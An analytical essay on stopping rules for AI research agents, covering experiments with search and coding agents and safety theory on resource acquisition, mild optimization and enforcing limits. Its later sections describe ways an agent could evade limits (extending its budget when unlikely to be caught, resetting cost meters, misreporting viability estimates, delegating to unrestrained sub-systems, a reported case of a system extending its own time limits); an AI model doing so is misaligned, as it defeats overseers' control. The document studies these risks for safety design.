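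The agents seldom acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they had no actions left, which counted as a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

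Continuing would make sense if an agent expected the tool to recover, but that does not explain every model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32.

### Stopping on evidence or on the clock

It is hard to tell from an agent's results why it stopped. If the tool fails from the start, useless results pile up with every step, so an agent that always answers at the sixth step will seem to be responding to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step. After six results, one agent may have seen nothing but useless ones, while another found something useful on its third search and then had three useless results. An agent that stops by the clock answers equally often in both situations. One that responds to a run of failures answers more often in the first. The measure is

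$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}),$$

averaged over decisions made after three to six results.

For the four open models without extra instructions, $\Delta$ was slightly negative. This could be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. A separate analysis that allowed for this still found that, in the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

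### Stating a rule and enforcing it

The original prompt did not mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents may have had no indication that continuing could lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt that added this information and a count of the remaining actions. They also tried a penalty of 0.05 points per search, with 1 point for a correct answer, and a written rule to stop after five useless results in a row. In a last condition, the harness enforced that rule by removing every action except answering.

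| Condition | $\Delta$ for Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Budget stated | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Budget and price stated | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Rule enforced | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Stating the budget made the three smaller models answer, but mostly on the last action allowed. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer. They made about twice as many searches but got no more answers right. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the written rule, and only partly. Showing the smaller models a running count of their useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop either.

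The values in the last row are high by construction because the harness did the stopping, so they are less informative than two other results. Enforcement raised the share of correct answers by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget did not delay the stopping point.

But enforcing the rule did not always produce the most correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B got 33% right with the budget stated and 24% with the rule enforced. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with the price stated, at 66% against about 61% under enforcement, although it then answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Stopping on evidence saves searches, but if searches are free and the deadline is known, waiting for the deadline loses nothing.

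A limit of five failures also suited this experiment, because the tool recovered after at most three. In an additional test, the tool recovered only after five failures, just as the rule ended the search. Enforcing the rule in that test lowered the share of correct answers by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. As in the monthly example, the right limit depends on how late success can come.

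Some agents were better at switching tools than at stopping. When Zhang and colleagues offered a slower backup search, Qwen3-32B had switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of the questions where the main tool failed throughout, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Coding after the tests have passed

A coding agent often has the opposite kind of evidence, a sign that its work may be finished. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 runs in which eight open models tried to fix real bugs in open-source software. They replayed each run, used tests hidden from the agent to check the code after every command, and added up the cost so far. Since a rule that only ends a run doesn't change the earlier steps, they could compare stopping with continuing on the same runs. Detecting a 2-point change in the share of bugs fixed takes 56 tasks this way,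 compared with about 1,200 if each policy needs new runs.

The main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. After its own tests first passed in mini-SWE-agent, it ran another 18 commands on average, mostly more tests and tidying up. In 80–87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch (the set of code changes) it already had.

| Qwen3.6-27B | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
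|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent's own tests passed | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those runs' cost that came after the first pass | 42% | 66% |
| Most that stopping at a pass could save without loss of quality | 25% | 57% |

The third row requires hindsight. Yang and colleagues tested a practical rule that ended a run once its tests had passed twice with no change to the patch in between. On 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, the rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of bugs fixed by an estimated 1.0 percentage point. They had decided beforehand to accept the rule only if they could rule out a loss of more than 2 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to do so. The rule had met this criterion in an earlier analysis, but the scoring there had missed some of the agents' changes.

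A simple cap on run length did worse. On the earlier scoring, a cap at the 75th percentile of run length saved 13–21% but lost up to 4.3 points, even if the agent submitted its current patch on reaching the cap.

#### Where the loss of quality comes from

The effect of a stopping rule on the share of bugs fixed is

$$\Delta Q = -r\,u\,\delta.$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, and $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later. $\delta$ is the number of patches those changes would have repaired minus the number they would have broken, divided by the number of changed patches. In SWE-agent, the rule stopped 88% of runs, the agent would have changed the patch in 40% of those, and $\delta$ was 0.08, so the loss was 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, $\delta$ was almost the same, at 0.07, but the agent would have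 changed the patch in only 10% of stopped runs, and the loss over all runs was 0.3 percentage points.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ was negative because its later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping it early saved 13.5% of the cost and raised the share of bugs fixed by an estimated 0.9 points. The rule almost never applied to models that rarely ran the project's tests or whose test runs rarely passed.

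A passing test is weak evidence that a bug is fixed. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs that the rule stopped. But most of the faulty patches would have stayed faulty if the runs had continued. In mini-SWE-agent, only 2–6% of the runs that passed their own tests had a faulty patch at that point and later repaired it. How long to wait also depends on how much a fixed bug is worth, just as it depends on the value of success in any single project. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass was best if a fixed bug was worth up to 300,000 tokens, but waiting for the fourth or fifth pass was best if it was worth 10 million.

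A stopping rule with perfect hindsight would have saved 75% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent if it could stop a run at any command, rather than only when tests passed. Stopping successful runs as soon as the patch was correct would account for 39 percentage points of the saving. The other 36 would come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded, most of which a rule that waits for tests to pass cannot identify.

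### Training an agent to stop

Telling Qwen3.6-27B to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. When asked directly at its first passing test, the model agreed to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although the patch already passed the hidden tests in most of the cases where it continued. On the same runs, a fresh copy of the model acting as a judge saved 14.0%, while the twice-passed rule saved 20.8%.

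Yang and colleagues then trained the model further on its own runs. They cut each run where the twice-passed rule would have ended it and added a submission there. To teach the model when to continue, they also included earlier points in the runs, each followed by what the agent had done next. On 256 tasks outside the training set, six separately trained versions saved an average of 30% with no external rule. Their bug-fix rate was 1.2 percentage points lower on average, ranging from 3.1 points lower to 1.2 points higher across versions, so a loss of more than 2 points again remains possible.

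The savings came from basing the decision to stop on the tests. Training on the same runs without the added submissions saved nothing. When Yang and colleagues put the submissions at random earlier points, the model gave up so readily that it fixed only 2.2% of bugs. In SWE-agent, training reproduced both the rule's savings and its weakness, cutting cost by 57% but lowering the share of bugs fixed by 3.2 percentage points.

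Training can also teach an agent to decide when to stop by how long it has been working. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. After ordinary training on examples of stopping and continuing, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. To correct this, they trained on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. The right decision was to stop if that exchange sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and to continue if it left the chance below 30%. They also added written explanations of each decision.

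The resulting model diagnosed correctly more often than stopping after a fixed number of questions did, when both asked the same number on average. Its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which the training had not covered, but the ordinarily trained model did worse there than stopping after a fixed number. The pairs seem to matter more than the explanations. On a test of 102 conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 85% for a model trained on the pairs alone and 66% for one trained on pairs with explanations. Liu and colleagues found other signs that explanations helped the model generalise, but the sample was small.

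The stopping rule can also be a separate program. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program that sets how many tools an agent gets before it starts work. The number is based on the chance that more tools will complete the set the agent needs, balanced against the downside of adding them. In a customer-service test, the program cut the average number of tools offered from 7 to 4.4, and the success rate was similar.

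### When to ask a person

An agent that cannot find something may be able to ask instead of giving up. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The answer is in past records with probability $p$, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

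$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

This is the monthly example again, with records that may not contain the answer in place of a line that may not be viable.

Suppose $p$ is 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.5, a search costs 0.1 and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available half the time, and answering takes 1 unit of their time. Once the agent has sent its question, finding the answer itself would save that unit and an expected wait of two periods, for a total of 3. While the person is unavailable, the agent should therefore keep searching as long as $3q(k)$ exceeds 0.1, so it should stop after five failed searches.

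The agent should send the person its question at once if the cost of interrupting them is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

An agent may be right to ask a person sooner if it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, because it can do that work while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do would waste that time, so it should try a promising search first. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of independent work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is working well.

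When several agents rely on one person to answer their questions, the best order can depend on all the questions waiting. Suppose task A is four times as urgent as task B, and an agent's own search would settle A with probability 0.75 but B with probability only 0.1. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can settle, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. A score computed from each task alone can't put A ahead of B in one case and behind it in the other, so an index rule fails here, as it does with switching costs.

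Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18–31% below that of three common rules. The model assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that every answer it finds or receives is correct. In practice, an agent that overrates its own searches would ask too late.

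### Sunk costs in language models

Tests have given conflicting results on whether language models escalate commitment as people do. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B whether to continue various projects, with and without a sentence about past spending. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gave Arkes and Blumer's investment question and a reworded version to Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text.

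| Study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues | One model divides $20 million after its earlier choice did badly | $4.7 million to the failing division, against $5.2 million if someone else had made the choice |
| Barkett and colleagues | Two models decide together as equals | Escalation in 99.2% of trials |
| Barkett and colleagues | One model decides and another advises | Escalation in 46.2% of trials |
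| Barkett and colleagues | A model plays an executive who has long championed the failing division | 69% of the money to that division |
| Bose | A model decides whether to continue a project | No effect of past spending in any of 12 conditions |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | A model decides whether to invest | Never invested, but past spending raised the probability of investing by 5 to 9 points |

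The studies disagree partly because of what they measured. Past spending never changed Jev's choice, so a study that recorded only choices would have found no effect. That probably doesn't explain Bose's result, because Bose sampled about 160 answers in each condition, and a rise of 5 to 9 points in how often gpt-oss-120B chose to continue should have been visible. A likelier reason is that Bose's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so past spending was unlikely to change the decision.

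The executive's behaviour is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The prompt tied the character's stock options and reputation to the failing division, and also gave the character a divorce and a child's college fees to pay. The model may have supported the division only because such a person plausibly would. The result for two agents of equal rank is more relevant to research agents that work in teams, but it comes from one model, and a tendency to agree with each other could explain it better than past spending does.

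Differences between models may also matter, but these three studies can't show how much, because no two of them gave the same task to different models. Imperatrice and colleagues cite two other studies that also disagree with each other. One found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and the other found effects that varied in size and direction with the model and the conditions.

None of these questions requires a model to abandon work in progress, so a good score on them doesn't show that an agent will stop. An agent that persists doesn't necessarily have a sunk-cost problem, either. In the failing-source experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B hardly ever stopped after one or two failures, when they had spent little, and were no more likely to stop after four or five.

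### From searching and coding to research

A research agent's failures are usually harder to interpret than a paragraph about the wrong subject. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on pages about the right subject with the relevant facts removed. The models called these pages useless 76–97% of the time, and after five such judgements in a row they gave an answer to 5–21% of questions. A failed experiment can be even harder to interpret, because the idea, the code or the measurement may be at fault. If an agent misjudges its failures, a stopping rule that counts failures will stop it at the wrong time.

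The coding results carry over best to research tasks with a quick automatic check, such as making a program faster. Most lines of research have no equivalent of a passing test, and Yang and colleagues' rule doesn't address the harder decision of whether to abandon a line that has not worked. Training agents to stop is also harder to apply to open research questions, because Liu and colleagues needed known diagnoses to label the right moment to stop, and open questions have no known answers.

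None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Yang and colleagues used only open models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, and Liu and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest agent in the failing-source experiment, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout, but it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. More capable models will probably do better, although one agent is weak evidence for this.

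Stronger models may also err by stopping too early. With extended reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool failed every time. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions. In the experiments on choosing the next computation, a GPT-5.5 agent stopped after about 18% of its calls and scored lower than a controller that kept going. A research agent's main fault may therefore not be persisting too long, so a developer would need to test its decisions both on lines of research that never work and on lines that work late.

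## Whether a stopping rule limits an AI research agent

Some well-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous assume that a capable agent can always use more resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with almost any goal is likely to seek more resources and better technology, because they would help it achieve that goal. A research agent seems to fit this description, because one more experiment nearly always raises the chance of a result at least slightly.

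The theory of stopping suggests a reply. Even a perfect maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, stops when the next unit of effort costs more than its expected gain. If $P(x)$ is the chance of success after $x$ units of effort, $V$ is the value of success and $c$ is the cost of a unit, the agent chooses $x$ to maximise

$$V P(x) - c x.$$

When each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before, the agent stops once $V P'(x)$ falls to $c$. Useful research therefore doesn't by itself require unlimited effort. Stopping on time also saves money, so developers have a commercial reason to want a good stopping rule.

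Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that resources can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take a lot of time and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligent system could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the system's desires.

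But the same is true of anyone who assumes high costs. An agent whose objective gives no weight to electricity has no reason to save it. The formula limits effort only if someone sets $c$ above zero in the agent's own objective.

### How far the limit can move

As the single-project examples showed, a larger prize or cheaper computation may prolong the work slightly or enormously, depending on the prior. This dependence is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know in advance how much computation an agent might use.

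The prior affects when an agent stops, even when the stakes are modest. In the monthly example with a prize of 40, raising the agent's initial belief that the project is viable from 50% to 70% makes it stop after 19 failures instead of 11. Doubling the prize would have as large an effect.

The rule guarantees that the spending expected at the start never exceeds the value of success, since otherwise the agent would do better not to begin. Actual spending can still go higher in an unlucky run. Suppose the agent's prior favours high success rates, so that the chance of success after $n$ failures is $2/(n+3)$. With a prize of 40 and a monthly cost of 1, it will work through 77 months of failure before giving up. The limit on expected spending also depends on the value assigned to success. If an agent's instructions value a cure at £1 trillion, the rule could allow it to spend hundreds of billions.

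### What the agent does before it stops

An agent's stopping rule accounts for costs to other people only if the agent's objective includes them. Suppose each month of the project also costs other people 0.5, perhaps because it slows a computing cluster they share. The full cost is then 1.5 a month, and the agent should stop after five failures. If it counts only its own costs, it will continue to eleven, which lowers the project's expected value, with everyone's costs included, from 1.4 to 0.3.

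Rare accidents can make a larger difference. Suppose each month of work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost other people 20,000. This adds 2 to the expected monthly cost, bringing it to 3. The first month is worth only 2, so nobody should start the project. An agent that ignores the risk will work on it for up to eleven months. A developer could add the expected harm to the agent's costs, though estimates of the probability of a rare accident are usually poor.

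A stopping rule also doesn't restrict the agent's methods. Suppose an agent could get a result by running experiments for ten months or by spending one month breaking into a rival laboratory's computers. Under a rule that compares effort with gain, the break-in is the better option, and the agent would stop early, having used few resources. Low effort is therefore weak evidence that an agent's work is harmless. The developer needs separate rules about what the agent may do.

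### Endless checking

Bostrom concludes that an AI system whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop, although this goal sounds safer than making as many as possible. After reaching a million, the system may have miscounted, or its memories may be false. As long as it assigns some probability to such errors, checking again has a slightly higher expected value than stopping, and so does building more equipment for checking.

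Suppose the system begins with a 1% chance of error, and each check halves the remaining chance by finding and correcting mistakes. The $n$-th check is then worth $0.01/2^n$ of the goal's value. If each check uses resources worth one millionth of that value, the system stops after 13 checks, because the thirteenth is worth 1.22 millionths and the fourteenth 0.61 millionths. If checks used no resources, every check would be worth doing and the system would never stop.

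In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the initial chance of error, $V$ is the value of the goal and $k$ is the cost of a check, the number of worthwhile checks is

$$n^* = \left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{\varepsilon V}{k} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and a negative result means no checks. This number grows slowly because each check removes half of the remaining error. Later checks may be less effective than that, for example because they repeat the same method. The last column below assumes that the chance of error after $n$ checks is $0.01/(n+1)$, which also halves at the first check but then falls more slowly.

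| Cost of a check, as a share of the goal's value | Checks if each halves the error | Checks if later ones help less |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 13 | 99 |
| One billionth | 23 | 3,161 |
| One trillionth | 33 | 99,999 |
| Zero | No limit | No limit |

Any fixed positive cost per check eventually ends the checking in both cases and rules out very large checks. After the thirteenth check in the example, the expected loss from the remaining error is 1.22 millionths of the goal's value. Perfect information can't be worth more than that, so the system should not build an expensive facility to obtain it.

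Bostrom's argument is still sound for the system he describes, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore doesn't count the resources it uses up as a loss. Most people stop checking that they have locked the door because they have other things to do, but a system with a single goal has no such reason to stop unless its designers give it one.

### Goals with a time limit

A time limit could also end the checking. Gallow gives the example of a system whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources or improving its own intelligence first would delay the milk, so doing either would be irrational.

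This works until the milk arrives. The system could then use any amount of resources confirming the delivery, because it could bring another quart if it found a mistake. A fixed deadline avoids this problem. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the system does in the eleventh minute can affect whether it succeeded. Checking further then has no value, just as a medical trial has none if it could not change which treatment doctors use.

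A repeated goal may have a similar effect. Suppose a system has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, and after checking, there is still a one-in-a-billion chance that this year's count is wrong. Taking over more of the planet for further checks might provoke people into shutting the system down. If the chance of that is one in a million, and a shutdown would stop production for ten years, the expected loss is 10,000 times the most the system could gain from the extra checks. But this protection depends on people being able to shut the system down, so it is weakest for the most powerful systems.

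A deadline limits how long a system works but not how much it can do in that time. A fast system with plenty of equipment could do a lot of damage in ten minutes.

### Task goals and mild optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In a version from *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, the broomstick has until 1 p.m. and succeeds if the cauldron is at least 90% full. A broomstick that maximises the probability of success will keep pouring until the deadline, even though the goal seems limited in space, time and effort. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full enough, since its cameras may be faulty, and another bucket always makes success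 slightly more likely.

Yudkowsky defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded space, for a limited time and with limited effort. He turns the broomstick's goal into a task by adding a second threshold. The broomstick may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to 90%, and once it has such a plan, it gains nothing from a better one.

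He objects that this solution permits modest effort but doesn't rule out excessive effort. Suppose ten buckets give a 97% chance of success and flooding the workshop gives 99.9999%. Both plans satisfy the goal, and nothing in it favours the ten buckets. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the missing property. A mildly optimizing agent, asked to paint one car pink, would paint the car and stop, without searching for extreme ways to become more certain that the car is pink.

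The threshold also does not prevent the agent from creating a maximiser. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build other systems might find that a maximiser easily meets the 95% requirement. The agent would use little effort itself, but the maximiser might use a great deal. The same problem can arise inside an agent if some part of it tries, for instance, to make memory use as efficient as possible.

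Penalising the broomstick for each bucket would favour the modest plan, but an agent that minimises its measured effort is still searching for an extreme. It might get people or other machines to carry the water, for example, because their work would not count as its own effort. Arbital raises the same concern about an agent that tries to minimise its side effects.

One partial solution is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015. It ranks a collection of ordinary plans, such as those people might try, and picks one at random from the best 1%. If one in 100,000 of the ordinary plans would be disastrous, this makes choosing a disastrous plan at most 100 times as likely, which raises the chance to at most one in 1,000. A maximiser would choose a disastrous plan every time if that plan ranked highest. However, the quantilizer's chance of choosing at least one disastrous plan could reach 63% over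 1,000 independent choices. It may also do poorly at research if good results are extremely rare among ordinary plans.

Arbital describes the quantilizer as incremental progress because it avoids a flaw of agents with a simple threshold, which are as ready to turn themselves into maximisers as to stay as they are. Arbital still describes building an agent that stays mild after modifying itself as an open problem.

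### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tries to design agents that avoid maximising altogether. In its basic design, an agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. If the target were only a minimum, the agent could still choose the largest total available.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market and buy one or two packs of three apples. If its target is an average of four apples, it can walk there and buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. An agent told to get at least four on average could buy two packs every time.

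At each step, if no action matches the target exactly, the agent picks one that would fall short and one that would exceed it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. SatisfIA proves that this method always meets the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve.

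A target for the average doesn't rule out extreme actions. In the project's example, an agent has to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet that target on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The design therefore needs further rules for choosing among the actions that would meet the target, and simple ones can fail. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One rule meant to discourage extremes leads it to harvest six on each of the first two days. A similar rule leads it to harvest nothing for four days and then six on each of the last two. Both rules look only one step ahead, and SatisfIA proposes rules that look further.

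The project also replaces the exact target with a range, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. If the broomstick's chance of success had to be between 95% and 98%, a plan with a 99.9999% chance would not qualify. But the broomstick could still flood the workshop with 97% probability and otherwise do nothing, so it would need a separate limit on damage.

These designs don't apply directly to current research agents. They require a fixed, hand-written decision procedure separate from the model of the world, whereas a research agent's decisions mostly come from a trained language model. The basic design also doesn't stop an agent from getting another system to do the maximising, a problem the project leaves aside for now.

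### Agents that can change their own limits

Suppose the harness limits an agent to 12 months on the monthly project with a prize of 80, where the best stopping point is 19 failures. After 12 failures, the right to continue for another seven months is worth 2.6, so an agent that cares only about the prize and the monthly cost would gain by extending its budget if doing so cost less than 2.6. If the agent had only a 10% chance of being caught, the developer would need a penalty above 26 to deter it.

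A budget of 20 months would create no such temptation, because the agent would already have stopped. A stopping rule in the agent's own objective can therefore make a budget easier to enforce, if the budget is slightly higher than the agent's stopping point. The rule and the budget conflict when the developer wants a tighter limit than the agent's own calculation supports, which is also when the developer most needs the budget.

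An agent may also gain by changing the costs in its calculation. If its objective gives weight to the electricity itself, deleting that weight would cause it to waste electricity later, which is a loss by its present objective. Gallow finds that rational agents have some bias towards preserving their desires. But if the cost is only a meter reading, an agent that can reset the meter can make all its later work appear to have no cost.

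An agent can change its own estimate more easily than a meter reading. If a project must end when its estimated probability of viability falls below 0.25, an agent that wants to continue only has to report 0.26. The agent might report this sincerely, because training that rewards persistence could have made it optimistic.

In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its system, The AI Scientist, had sometimes tried to extend its own time limits instead of making its experiments faster. Critics replied that nobody appeared to have forbidden this and that the system seemed to be editing experiment code, as its developers had asked.

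A developer can prevent both misunderstanding and deliberate evasion by stating the limit clearly and keeping it in software that the agent can't edit. Developers can also try to make the model itself respect limits. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. According to the magazine THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that used up its budget would then have to report failure, even if a few more experiments would probably have brought success.

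Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that models also must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, or expand their goals beyond what their operators requested. Any other AI system to which a model delegates work must follow safety limits at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down. This last requirement addresses the loophole in Yudkowsky's threshold, where an agent meets its target by building something less restrained.

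The draft went out for six weeks of public consultation, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. The code's effect will depend partly on how the company trains and scores its models. If a model gets full credit for an undetected workaround but none for an honest failure, its training will reward behavior that the code forbids.

### Ending one project and starting another

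A rule that ends each project on time does not necessarily limit an agent's total effort, because the total grows with the number of projects. Suppose an agent has 1,000 independent lines of research like the one with a prize of 40. The rule ends each line after at most eleven months, but every line is worth starting, so the agent should work on all of them, for a total of about 8,900 months on average.

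An agent that can keep thinking of new lines of research may never run out of work. Opportunity cost makes it abandon each line sooner, but it then uses the computation on the next one. The programme should end only when no remaining line is worth the computation, and neither is looking for new ones. The autoresearch design has no such condition, so a person normally has to stop it.

Successful research can also make more research worthwhile. Suppose an agent drops a line of research after 11 failures and then discovers a way to halve the cost of computation. The best stopping point moves to 19 failures, so the agent should return to that line and to any others it dropped after 11. A developer who wants to limit total effort therefore needs a budget for the whole programme that does not rise automatically when computation becomes cheaper.

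### Four ways to impose a limit

A developer can let the agent apply its own stopping rule, state a rule in the agent's instructions, enforce a limit through the harness, or have people renew the agent's funding in stages.

| Arrangement | What ends the work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies its own rule | Its estimate that the next step isn't worth the cost | It can use all the evidence the agent has | It depends on the agent's objective and estimates |
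| Instructions state a rule | The agent follows the instructions | It takes little effort to add | The agent may not follow it |
| The harness enforces a limit | Software removes the agent's ability to continue | It doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation | It covers only what the software measures and controls |
| People renew funding in stages | A reviewer refuses the next payment | The reviewer can consider methods and costs to others | It takes people's time and often relies on the agent's reports |

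The failing-source experiment gives some reason to prefer enforcing a stopping rule to only writing it down. But a harness can enforce a budget much more easily than a rule about evidence, because a budget requires only a count of tokens, hours or money. To enforce a rule about whether a line of research is still viable, the harness needs a probability that it is, and if the agent supplies that probability, the agent still largely controls when the work ends.

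The harness could instead use evidence it records itself, such as the number of failed tests, or take the estimate from a separate model that has no stake in the project. But a count of failures doesn't measure how informative each one was, and a separate model may share the agent's mistakes, especially if the two had similar training.

The harness should also count work that the agent gives to other systems. If an agent has a limit of 100 hours of computation but can start ten programs that each get their own 100 hours, the real limit is 1,100 hours.

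Of the four arrangements, only reviews by people routinely bring in someone who can object to how the agent is working, even when the project is going well. How much they reduce the expected gain depends on how often they take place. In the monthly example with a prize of 40, suppose each review subtracts 0.2 from the gain, as much as a fifth of a month's work. Monthly reviews, with a stop after eleven failures, cut the expected gain from 4.8 to 3.2. Reviews every three months, with a stop after twelve, cut it only to 4.3. The project then runs a month too long, but the extra month reduces the expected gain much less than the additional reviews would.

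Longer stages also let an agent do more before anyone reviews its work. At autoresearch's rate of about 12 experiments an hour, an agent would finish nearly 300 between daily reviews. Defining a stage by the resources the agent may use and the actions it may take would be safer than setting an end date, because a faster agent would then reach its next review sooner. The harness can enforce the end of each stage by pausing the agent until a person approves more funding. If nobody responds, the agent should stay paused.

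Staged funding also fails if reviewers approve every request. An agent can produce a new plan or an encouraging interpretation of a failed experiment in minutes, and the reviewer may have no independent way to check it. The experiments on human decisions suggest that it may help if the reviewer writes down the conditions for renewal before the stage begins, then asks a colleague to examine the raw results before reading the agent's account.
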